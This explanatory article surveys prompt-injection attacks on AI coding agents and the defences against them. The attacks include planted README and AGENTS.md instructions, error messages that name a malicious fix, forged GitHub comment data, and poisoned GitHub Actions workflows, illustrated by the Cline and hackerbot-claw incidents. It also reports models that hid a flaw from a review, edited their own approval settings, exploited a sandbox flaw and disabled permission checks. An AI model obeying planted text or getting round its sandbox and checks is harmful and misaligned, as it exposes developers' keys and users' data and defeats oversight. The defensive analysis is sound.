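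The institute, which is critical of the AI industry, built an attack that avoids blunt commands. Its researchers copied geopy, a Python library for looking up places, and added a short note to the README recommending a security-checking script. The script started a malicious program. To make that program look safe, the researchers included the source code of a harmless program with the same name. Then they asked the agent to test the library's security.

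The agent found the script, judged it relevant to the job and ran it. The attack worked on Claude Code with three models, the newest being Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex with GPT-5.5, even though both tools had automated reviewers switched on. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained any prompt injection, and neither model found the injection.

This proof of concept shows that the attack can work, but not how often it does. It also shows why such text is hard to filter out. Only the script that the README note recommends is malicious. The note itself contains no order to an AI, and a human contributor would take it as ordinary advice.

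Other attacks get past the automated reviewer. Willison describes one by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Claude Code with Opus 5. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time. The agent unpacks a downloaded archive and runs innocent-looking code, without noticing that the code will load a file from the archive in place of a standard part of Python.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) gives a less hand-picked rate. It ran 30 tests on each agent with malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, files and web pages. Attacks succeeded in seven tests on Codex (23.3%) and five on Claude Code (16.7%), too few to rank the agents. These rates are far below those in *Your AI, My Shell*, probably in part because models have improved, but also because the instructions weren't in files that the agent is meant to obey.

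### Error messages that name a fix

Coding agents spend much of their time running something, reading the error and trying again. An attacker can exploit this by writing the error.

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated the attack for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The agent reads the setup notes and installs the listed packages. Like many legitimate packages, one of them does not work until the user initialises it, and its error message gives the command to do so.

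The agent runs the command, which starts a setup script. The script looks up what appears to be a configuration value in the domain name system, the internet's directory of site addresses, which can also store short text. The text is actually a command, which the script runs. The attacker then has a live connection to the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions, while the screen shows only that setup has finished.

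The malicious command isn't in the repository, so searching the repository won't find it, and the attacker can change it at any time without touching the project. The agent never sees the command, which arrives after the agent has made its only decision, to fix an error.

Hall and Engelbrecht go too far, however, when they write that the repository contains no malicious code and that no scanner would catch the attack. The setup script fetches text from the internet and runs it unread. A careful reviewer could object to that without knowing what the text will be, and a scanner could look for the same pattern. A hurried human who followed the setup notes would also fall for the attack. An agent adds speed and a habit of treating the suggested command as the obvious next step.

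Another version of the attack doesn't require a repository. Sentry collects crash reports from running apps, and the key for sending it a report is public because websites include it in the code they send to every visitor. Tenet, a security company, used such keys to submit fake crash reports that contained a suggested fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, when a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the fake report through a connector and runs the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges.

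The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked 85% of the time in Tenet's controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also found 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning that an outsider could have sent them a fake report, not that anyone did.

Real developers' agents at more than 100 companies ran test code sent by a Tenet researcher, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Tenet told Sentry about the attack in June 2026, and Sentry added a filter for such content.

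### Forged data about who wrote something

In all of these attacks, the agent does something the attacker suggested, so a careful developer might restrict whose suggestions it follows. For example, Mara could ask her agent to read a GitHub discussion of a bug and apply only the fix that the project's maintainer recommends. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this restriction that worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

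When an agent fetches a GitHub discussion, it receives a list of comments, each with labelled fields for the author, the author's role and the text. GitHub fills in the first two fields, so they are trustworthy, while the commenter controls the text. An attacker can post a comment whose text imitates the end of one comment and the start of another, including a maintainer's name and role. GitHub still records one comment by a stranger, but the model may read it as two, the second apparently from the maintainer and containing a command that supposedly fixes the bug under discussion.

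An ordinary program wouldn't make this mistake, because the tool that fetches the comments marks any punctuation inside them as plain text. A model doesn't apply such rules strictly but infers where one comment ends and the next begins, so a rough imitation of that boundary can fool it. When Choi and colleagues tested models on extracting facts from structured data, forgeries using the marked punctuation fooled GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of cases. Forgeries with dollar signs in place of the quotation marks, which no program would accept, still fooled it in 38.8%. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the standard forgery worked between 31.3% and 43.3% of the time.

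A planted command and forged data differ in how the model treats the attacker's text. An agent's input consists of instructions, trusted data such as an author's name, and untrusted data such as the text of a comment. The attacker can write only in the untrusted part. With a planted command, the model behaves roughly as if the attacker's text were among the instructions, so it abandons or adds to the user's task. With forged data, the model behaves as if that text were among the trusted data, so it carries on with the user's task but relies on false information.

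Companies have mostly trained models and built filters to catch planted commands rather than forgeries. In simulated office work, such as handling email and bank payments, 935 planted commands succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.2 0.2% of the time, while the team's 108 forgeries succeeded 49.1% of the time. A prompt-injection filter flagged about a third of the commands and none of the forgeries.

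That contrast probably overstates the gap. The planted commands came from an existing public benchmark, which developers have had time to defend against, while the researchers wrote the forgeries themselves. *AutoRedClaw*'s results suggest that planted commands still work on coding agents fairly often. The office figures also don't give a success rate for coding agents, on which the researchers showed only that the attacks work.

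In one of those demonstrations, an outsider proposes a malicious change to a project, and the developer asks an agent to review it and merge it if it is safe. The outsider's description of the change includes a fake record of the agent having already fetched the code, followed by harmless code. The model treats this as its own earlier work, approves the harmless code and merges the malicious change. The attack worked on all three coding agents.

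By default, the agents asked the user for permission before running the command or merging the change. But their explanation came from the same misreading, so Mara would read that the maintainer had recommended the fix and have good reason to approve it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the researchers' reports. In the meantime, Mara could catch the forgery by opening the discussion in her browser, where GitHub shows the real author of each comment, though she had asked the agent to read it for her.

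## What can an outsider do when agents run inside a code host's automation?

When an agent runs inside a code host's automation, there may be nobody to read the GitHub discussion before a fix is approved, as Mara could have done. A stranger posts a bug report or proposes a change, GitHub starts a temporary machine (a runner), and the agent begins work while the project's maintainers are asleep. The runner may also hold credentials that can change the project's code or release a new version, so tricking one agent can put everyone who installs the software at risk.

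Maintainers control GitHub's automation, called Actions, with workflow files that specify which events start a job and what the job does. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that mention Google's Gemini equivalent. Strangers can start only some of these workflows, so the number of exposed projects is smaller, and nobody has measured it.

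### One run, step by step

Suppose Mara publishes the booking site's code as an open-source project and adds an agent that reviews every proposed change. A stranger forks (copies) the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request.

A pull request starts Mara's workflow. GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests is fairly safe. Houwing (2026) explains in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that a run from a fork gets no secrets, and its token (a temporary key to the repository) can only read. But the agent needs a paid key to reach its model, and that key is a secret. To get automatic reviews of strangers' work, Mara may switch to `pull_request_target`, a trigger that supplies the project's secrets and can supply a token that writes. She could still let the job start only for people she knows, or only after she has looked at the change.

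Next, the workflow copies the code onto the runner, a step called checkout. If it copies the proposed version, the stranger's files are now on a machine that holds Mara's secrets. Checkout also saves the token to disk by default so that later steps can use it, though one line in the workflow would prevent this.

The agent then loads its instruction files. If the stranger added a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, the agent may treat it as the project's own guidance, even though nobody on the project has accepted it. The workflow should take these files from Mara's main branch, which the stranger can't change.

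When the agent acts, planted text steers it much as it would on Mara's laptop, but nobody sees an approval prompt. If the agent can run any shell command, it can open the file that contains the token. An agent that reviews code usually needs only to read the change and post a comment.

Finally, the agent pastes the token into its review, where anyone can read it. A read-only token for a public repository is of little use to an attacker, but a job that reads text from strangers should never hold a token with write access or an npm publishing key.

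### Testing the attack on real workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested prompt injection in real workflows run by GitHub, whereas many tests simulate the agent's tools and return made-up output. For each test, their program created a new public repository, installed a workflow, and opened a pull request or issue that contained an attack. When the job finished, the program checked the outcome, such as whether a token had appeared in a comment, and deleted the repository.

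The team tried 11 attacks on five workflows, which ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, an open-source coding tool. Most of the attacks tried to steal a credential or make the reviewer miss a flaw. One tried to list the owner's private repositories, and another to run up the owner's bill. Not every attack applied to every workflow. Of the 23 combinations that did apply, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Each company's agents were vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

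Planted instruction files were by far the most effective attack route. Seven of nine models followed the planted file in both of the attacks tried on them, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. Text in a pull request or issue worked on only three of the nine, excluding the billing attack: GPT-4o mini and two of Google's cheaper Flash models. In one pair of tests, an instruction to recover the project's Gemini key failed in every run when placed in the pull request's description and succeeded in every run when placed in GEMINI.md. Using a newer model doesn't reliably prevent this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model tested, followed both planted files.

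The attacks on the reviewer's judgement may be the hardest to block, because they need neither credentials nor shell access. In one, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. It also added a CLAUDE.md file with a note that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the file was absent.

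On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs with a given model or failed in all five. Isbarov and colleagues point out that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%. Two of the instruction-file attacks also worked every time on GitLab, another code host, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Simulators would have missed most of the attacks that worked. The team compared three simulators with live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task, 14 of which worked on GitHub. AgentDojo, the best of the three, missed ten of those 14 and predicted success for eight combinations that failed. The other two missed all 14. A simulated shell has no file where checkout has saved a token, so an agent that obeys the attacker finds nothing to steal.

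Real runs also ruled out an attack that had looked serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested planting instructions in error logs, so that an agent repairing a failed build would move a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of data the workflow checks for.

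These results apply to projects that let strangers start an agent without approval, and many projects don't. The team changed Google's example workflow to the riskier trigger so that the agent would have its key. It kept the ordinary trigger for Claude and Codex, but the paper doesn't explain how those agents got their keys, which GitHub withholds from forks under that trigger. Anthropic's *Security* (2025) also says that only users with write access can start the company's action unless the maintainers override this. The experiments are good evidence of what a running agent does, but weaker evidence of how many projects an outsider could attack.

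### How an issue title could reach Cline's releases

Cline, one of the companies in those tests, had already suffered a real attack on its own project. In December 2025, its maintainers added an agent, Claude, to sort incoming issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent, which could run shell commands. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested it on his own copy of the project. He reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that a title written to look like a tool error made Claude install a package of his choice in every attempt.

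The maintainers had not given the sorting job publishing keys or permission to change the code. But it shared a cache, where GitHub stores files to speed up later jobs, with the workflow that released a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the sorting job could fill the cache with junk until GitHub discarded the real files, then put altered files in their place. The nightly workflow would load the altered files, and it had publishing keys that also worked for Cline's main releases.

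Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried several more times to reach Cline. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline then began replacing its keys but deleted the wrong npm key. On 17 February, someone used the key that was still active to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer.

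According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), the altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected was probably lower. Cline describes the addition as harmless and says nobody's data was stolen. Likhith, whose employer sells supply-chain monitoring, considers it dangerous because OpenClaw keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer. Either way, an attacker with the same key could have published something much more harmful.

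The thief probably got in through the issue-sorting agent. Khan calls it the most obvious path, and he found signs of a tampered cache in nightly runs that failed between 31 January and 3 February. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* also shows an account called "glthub-actions" opening and closing test issues in late January.

Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using the cache in any job that holds publishing keys. It no longer keeps a long-lived npm key, and each release now carries a signed record of the source and build that produced it. When staff replace a key, they must test that the old one no longer works.

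Cline had explicitly allowed anyone to start the agent, which Anthropic's documentation calls a significant security risk. However, *GitInject* lists Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues as allowing this too, so the example may be partly to blame.

### A bot that attacked seven projects

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public projects. It described itself as an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, gives totals ranging from four to six successes, but the individual cases are clearer. Job logs confirm that the attacker's code ran in three projects, and unexplained delays suggest that it ran in two more. One attempt stopped partway, and one failed.

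Six of the seven attacks exploited workflows rather than deceiving an AI. The workflows ran a stranger's code or pasted a branch name or file name into a shell command. The worst attack hit Trivy, a widely used security scanner. The attacker's code ran in a `pull_request_target` workflow and stole a powerful access token. The attacker used the token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious file to an extension marketplace. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, removed the workflow, revoked the marketplace key and restored the repository. Sharma doesn't say how many users were affected.

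The remaining attack targeted an AI reviewer. The attacker replaced a project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to vandalise the README, commit the change and post a fake approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack both times and warned the maintainers. Sharma calls this the only defence that held, but the workflow also barred the agent from editing files. If Claude had followed the instructions, it could have posted the fake approval but not vandalised the README.

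*GitInject*'s planted files did work on the slightly older Sonnet 4.5, but their requests were much less conspicuous, so the two results don't show that the newer model is safer.

Outsiders also still target ordinary workflow flaws, and an agent gives them another way into automation that was often weak already. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the security company Radware found at least 83 malicious posts to 61 projects, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September. The posts used shell commands rather than instructions for an AI, and Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases.

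### What GitHub now blocks by default

GitHub has known about many of these weaknesses for years, but fixing them can break existing projects. In 2023 it made the workflow token read-only by default, but Houwing notes that this applied only to new organisations and repositories. Older ones have to opt in, and maintainers then have to list the jobs that need write access.

Since 2021, GitHub has required a maintainer to approve workflows before a first-time contributor's pull request can start them (GitHub, 2021). This delays newcomers and gives maintainers more to review. The rule covers pull requests but not issues, so it would not have protected Cline. It also did not stop hackerbot-claw, whose account was days old when it triggered workflows in several projects.

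GitHub added stronger defaults in the summer of 2026. The standard checkout step no longer fetches a fork's code in the most common dangerous setups, including `pull_request_target`, unless maintainers switch the old behaviour back on. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that the change does not cover code fetched in other ways or workflows triggered by a comment. Hackerbot-claw attacked at least three of its targets through comment-triggered workflows.

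Projects that use a general version of checkout, such as "version 4", got the fix automatically in July. Projects that pinned an exact version to guard against tampering with checkout have to update it themselves.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes another new default, which prevents jobs from writing to the main shared cache if outsiders can start them. This would have closed the route from Cline's issue-sorting job to its nightly release. A few projects will need a separate workflow to save their files.

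GitHub also holds suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until someone with write access approves them. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that GitHub hasn't disclosed what it looks for or how many false alarms to expect. Rules that limit which users and events can start workflows are still optional. GitHub's network firewall is also optional. It is in technical preview and, according to GitHub, only records outgoing traffic so far.

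### Separating the job that reads from the job that writes

These defaults don't change how trust works inside a job. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary Action shares one level of trust, so a deceived agent can reach the job's secrets and contact any server. GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows split the work into separate jobs. The agent runs in a job with no secrets, read-only access and a short list of permitted websites, and it can only propose changes or comments. Another job checks the proposals for leaked secrets and malicious code, and a third, which has write permission, carries them out.

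These protections are defaults only for projects that adopt Agentic Workflows. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says the system also ignores pull requests from forks unless maintainers allow them, so outsiders get no automatic review. Maintainers can also hide strangers' text from the agent, but GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says an agent that sorts issues has to read what the community writes.

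An agent with read-only access can still leak private information. In a demonstration that Levi describes in *GitLost*, researchers at Noma Security posted an issue in an organisation's public repository and got an Agentic Workflow to reveal data from the organisation's private ones. This suggests that an agent that answers strangers should be able to read only what strangers may see.

Agent makers control how instruction files load. Before version 1.0.74, Claude Code Action accepted a list of connectors from the proposed change, which could let an outsider run code and steal secrets. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751* reports that the action now restores that list and the `.claude` settings folder from the trusted branch. If Anthropic also has the action restore CLAUDE.md from that branch, the planted files in *GitInject* should stop working against it. The drawback is small, since a maintainer who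 changes the project's instructions would only have to merge them before the agent follows them.

Limits on tools can also fail. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how a broken list of permitted tools in Google's Gemini action helped researchers get from a public issue to control of a cloud project.

Isbarov and colleagues measured what several defences cost by running nine attacks and five legitimate review tasks against each:

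| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) | Attacks that still worked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the token during checkout | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove all Markdown files before the review | 4 | 3 |
| Those three measures together | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four measures | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |

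A difference of one task out of five is weak evidence of how much work a project would lose. Not saving the token is the easiest choice, because it takes one line and broke nothing in the tests. Removing Markdown files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, stops the planted instructions but also hides legitimate changes to documentation. It would miss instructions that some agents load from other kinds of file.

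An agent that can't merge can't put bad code into the project by itself, but if it is deceived, it still posts a misleading review, and a maintainer who trusts that review may merge the code. Running the agent only for trusted authors avoids this, but maintainers then have to review strangers' code themselves.

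## Which limits on a coding agent still hold after it is deceived?

GitHub's Agentic Workflows keep secrets and write access away from the agent, which protects a project even when somebody deceives the agent. Much of the work on prompt injection instead tries to make the model less likely to obey planted text. In its safety summary for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI likewise separates training the model from restricting the product with sandboxes and network settings.

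A sandbox can protect a developer's keys even when an attacker is choosing the agent's commands, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool. Training changes how often attacks succeed, but a successful attack does as much harm as it would have without the training.

### Teaching the model to ignore planted text

In adversarial training, a developer creates documents containing planted instructions, gives the model tasks that use them, and rewards it for carrying on with the user's task. Maloyan and Namiot describe a related method, SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions over those that follow them. It cut the attack success rate from 96% to 2%. But a model trained this way learns from attacks its developer thought of, and Maloyan and Namiot note that early results suggest limited protection against other attacks.

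An input filter is usually a separate model that reads a web page or file before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Filtering is hard in programming because legitimate documents are full of commands, and instruction files contain little besides commands. A filter strict enough to block the README in AI Now Institute's attack, which only recommended a script, would also block ordinary setup notes.

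The harness can also mark text by its source. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it alongside Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter. Spotlighting puts untrusted text between delimiters, inserts a marker throughout it or encodes it, so that the model can distinguish it from the user's words. This adds little overhead, but the model can still follow instructions in marked text. Marking also gives little protection against a poisoned AGENTS.md, because the harness would label that file as guidance.

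### What the 85% figure measures

Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, from January 2026, contains the best-known estimate of how well these defences work. It puts attack success above 85% against leading defences when attackers adapt. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place, tries an attack, sees what happens and changes the wording, often with a program that searches for wordings automatically. The review gives these rates for six filters:

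| Filter | Attack success first reported | Attack success when attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | under 5% | 93% |
| PromptGuard | under 3% | 91% |
| PIGuard | under 5% | 89% |
| TaskTracker | under 8% | 85% |
| Instruction detection | under 12% | 82% |
| Model Armor | under 10% | 78% |

Maloyan and Namiot took their success rates mainly from three sources and did not repeat any of the experiments, so the 85% is not an average over 78 studies. The rates for adaptive attacks come from one of those sources, a paper by Nasr and colleagues. Only three of the six filters in the table have rates above 85%, although the average is 86%.

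The review also defines the 85% figure inconsistently. In one place, it is the share of attack types that compromised at least one platform, which is a much weaker claim because an attack counts even if it fails on every other platform. The review gives the minimum success rate of adaptive attacks as 78% in one section and 90% in another. It counts 18 defences in its abstract and 12 in its introduction.

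Even so, the table is strong evidence for the narrower conclusion that a low published rate is a poor guide to how a filter will perform against a determined attacker. Each of these filters did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed against people who were trying to beat it.

The rates in the table don't measure how likely Mara's agent is to obey a planted command, because the researchers had advantages that someone who plants a paragraph in a template usually lacks. They could try many times, and one of their search methods, gradient descent, normally needs access to a model's internal workings. The rates also don't apply to sandboxes, because all six defences try to detect attacks rather than contain them.

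### Newer models and their test results

Recent models resist planted text much better in their makers' tests. In coding tests from Anthropic's June 2026 safety report (system card) for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against the older Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario (Digital Applied, 2026). VentureBeat reports a February result in which Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so its higher attack success rate probably reflects a harder test.

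How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The tests include a fallback that users also get, in which a safety filter can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so the results are for both models and the filter together. OpenAI's results are less encouraging for agents. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside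 content, which is how a stranger reaches Mara's agent.

Repeated attempts also raise a low success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others and repeated attempts helped less in those.

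An attacker can make many attempts without extra work. Anthropic points out that the same malicious email can go to a thousand inboxes, and a file planted in a popular template can likewise reach many agents. If 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, a planted file of similar quality would deceive about four of every 1,000 agents that read it.

The average attack success rates that makers report can also hide one very effective attack. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as writing that the success rate "drops to ~0" when Opus 5 is combined with attack filters and the automated reviewer. Yet Johann Rehberger reports that his attack usually gets past the same model and reviewer. Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic's figure is a rate across a set of tests, while Rehberger built a single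 attack to beat this particular product. Mara should therefore choose a resistant model, but she shouldn't leave her keys where only the model's judgement protects them.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data by planting text: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Mara's agent meets all three because it can access her saved keys, reads the stranger's template, and can use her internet connection.

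Removing any one of three conditions stops an attacker from stealing data through a deceived agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content where the attacker can write, and the ability to send information out. Noma Security's attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows worked because the agent met all three conditions, and read-only access didn't stop it from posting its answer in public.

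The trifecta tests only for data theft. A coding agent that can't send anything out could still delete the project or add a backdoor to the booking site. Meta's "Rule of Two", which Maloyan and Namiot recommend, covers more of these risks. It allows an agent at most two of the following: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that reads strangers' packages and edits files already has two, so under this rule it should have no access to sensitive data.

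Mara could follow the rule by dividing the work between two sessions. One would read documentation and write code without any keys. The other would hold the key for publishing the site but read nothing that a stranger wrote, so it couldn't read the new code either unless she had checked it.

### Limits that don't depend on the model

When a harness runs a command in a sandbox, it gives the operating system a list of the folders the command may read or change and a rule about network access. The operating system blocks any attempt to exceed these limits, regardless of why the model produced the command, so a more persuasive README doesn't help an attacker get past them.

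A sandbox protects only against what runs inside it. If it covers shell commands but not connectors, planted text can still lead the agent to use Mara's GitHub account. The agent must also be unable to change the file that defines its limits. Maloyan and Namiot describe a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot that allowed planted text to make the agent turn off approval prompts in its own settings. Microsoft fixed it that August by requiring an explicit step from the user. In Forever Security's tests a year later, Codex changed its own settings for the whole computer, so the problem remains.

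Sandboxes have bugs too, and capable models can find them. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox, an incident the company rates as low severity. In the company's own use, the model occasionally worked around broken permission checks or started helper agents with the checks disabled. It did so while trying to finish the user's task, in less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the next version was less inclined to escape in controlled tests. But if a sandbox holds only because the model isn't inclined to leave, it offers little protection once an attacker is giving the instructions.

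Cutting off the network entirely blocks a lot of ordinary work. A network allow-list is a compromise that names the sites a program may contact and blocks the rest. Maloyan and Namiot prefer this to a list of forbidden sites because nobody can list every server an attacker might rent. The protection depends on which sites are permitted. An attacker could use a site that accepts uploads from anyone to get stolen data out, but would gain little from one that only serves documentation.

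Short-lived credentials limit the damage a thief can do with a stolen key. The key expires after a set time, perhaps an hour, and ideally gives access only to what the task requires. A thief can still use the key before it expires. Cline's attacker used a publishing key that still worked eight days after the flaw became public. It is safer to keep the key outside the sandbox, where a small program attaches it to approved requests. A deceived agent could then misuse the service during the session but couldn't steal the key.

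Permission prompts are weaker than any of these because they rely on a person to spot the danger, and most of Anthropic's testers missed it. Software flaws can also let an attack bypass the prompts. Liu and colleagues list several cases in which an attack could begin before the user saw a warning, and describe older versions of Cursor in which the list of permitted commands failed to cover every command.

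Maloyan and Namiot suggest that agents ask for approval less often. An agent would read project files silently and log its edits, but ask before running shell commands, using the network or opening another project. It could never touch credentials or system settings. This ban is the most useful rule because it holds even if the user approves every request. The proposal might not reduce the number of prompts by much, since coding agents run shell commands constantly.

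### One planted command, three agents

Suppose the AGENTS.md file in Mara's template contains a command that collects saved keys and sends them to the author's server. The model is deceived in every case, and only the limits on the agent differ.

| Limits on the agent | What Mara loses | Useful work the limits block |
|---|---|---|
| None (full access) | Her saved keys, and control of whatever they open, such as private repositories and npm packages | None |
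| Permission prompts | The same if she approves, nothing if she refuses | Any job that has to run while she is away |
| Sandbox with no network or secrets | No keys, but the command can damage the copy of the project in the sandbox | Installing the calendar package, reading documentation online, sending a test reminder, uploading the code, publishing the site |

If the agent has full access, the loss continues after Mara closes it, because the thief can use each key until she replaces it. She may not know which keys the command found. If one of them opens the clinic's database, the patients lose their privacy too.

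Prompts help only if Mara notices the command among the routine setup steps. If she refuses it, she has good reason to stop and read the template.

In the sandbox, the command runs but achieves almost nothing, because it can't access any keys or reach the server. If Mara keeps a clean copy of the project elsewhere, she can throw the damaged one away.

The harder problem is that Mara will eventually take the finished site out of the sandbox. Liu and colleagues found that disabling an agent's direct access to the terminal didn't fully stop attacks, because malicious code could end up in files that developers would later run themselves. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction to change the booking site rather than to hand over Mara's keys. The change could do harm once the site is live, because the live site has a network connection and the password to the patient database.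 The sandbox gives Mara a chance to inspect the code before then, but she has to find the harmful change herself.

She can recover some of the blocked work without giving the agent full access. She could install the packages in a separate step, with the network on and no keys present, and then turn the network off before the agent starts. Another job could upload the result after a check, as GitHub's design does. This takes time to set up, and it works better when she knows in advance which packages the project needs than when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another.

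### Tracking where data came from

A sandbox applies the same rules to every command, whether it originated with Mara or with a stranger's blog post. Information-flow designs are meant to distinguish between such sources. An ordinary program outside the model labels each piece of data with its source, and anything computed from that data inherits the label. Before a tool call, the program checks whether data with that label may be used for that purpose.

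CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with two models. One plans the steps from the user's request and never receives untrusted text. The other reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and it returns only pieces of information, such as a date. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks the labels.

If Mara asks the agent to email the clinic a summary of a GitHub discussion, strangers' comments can affect the summary's wording and could make it false, but they can't change the address, because the plan took it from Mara's request. If a comment supplied another address, the comment would carry a stranger's label, and the software would refuse to send anything there. These labels should also help against the forged comments that Choi and colleagues tested, since a stranger can imitate a maintainer's name in the text but can't change a label that GitHub's record determines.

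Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieves provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tests. "Provable" here means that the guarantee follows from the software's rules and doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Microsoft's FIDES also uses information-flow control, and PYMNTS describes its protection as deterministic. Progent, a simpler approach, lets developers write rules about which tools an agent may use. It reduced the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%.

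These designs are hard to apply to programming. AgentDojo mostly covers office tasks such as email and payments, where the user can usually state the important actions in advance. A coding agent often learns what to do next from text that strangers wrote, such as setup notes or an error message that names a fix. If such text may never influence a command, the agent can't follow the setup notes. But if Mara can approve exceptions, she has to read approval prompts again, though perhaps fewer of them, and with each command's source clearly stated.

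### What three agents allow by default

Few users will build any of this themselves, so an agent's default settings matter. At the end of 2025, the makers' documentation described three different sets of defaults for agents on a user's own computer. These defaults change often, and the table includes one later change that Anthropic announced in 2026.

| Agent | Shell commands by default | Network access for those commands |
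|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | Run in a sandbox that limits which files they can change. Codex asks before going beyond it. | Off |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Run with the user's permissions, with a prompt for most commands that do more than read. In 2026 an automated reviewer replaced most prompts. The sandbox was optional. | Available once a command has approval |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Run with the user's permissions after a prompt. The sandbox was optional. | Available once a command has approval |

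Of the three, the Codex default depends least on anyone noticing the attack. Commands could still read Mara's keys, because the sandbox restricted reading much less than it restricted changes. The default relied on blocked network access to stop the keys from being sent out.

The other two defaults relied on the user's judgement or, in Claude Code since the change, a model's. Anthropic's reviewer model did much better than people in the company's test, but it can still make the wrong decision. Users of Claude Code and Gemini CLI could add a firmer limit by switching on the sandbox.

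The stricter default would interrupt Mara within minutes, because Codex would have to ask before downloading the calendar package. She would very probably agree, since the booking site needs a calendar. Her approval would also cover any script the package runs during installation.

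## How often do models invent package names, and do attackers use them?

When Codex asks to download a calendar package, Mara sees a command containing a package name. Approving it makes sense only if that name belongs to the package she needs. Models sometimes produce names that nobody has published, which researchers call package hallucination. If the name is still unregistered, the installation fails and Mara loses a minute, but if an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code can run on her laptop.

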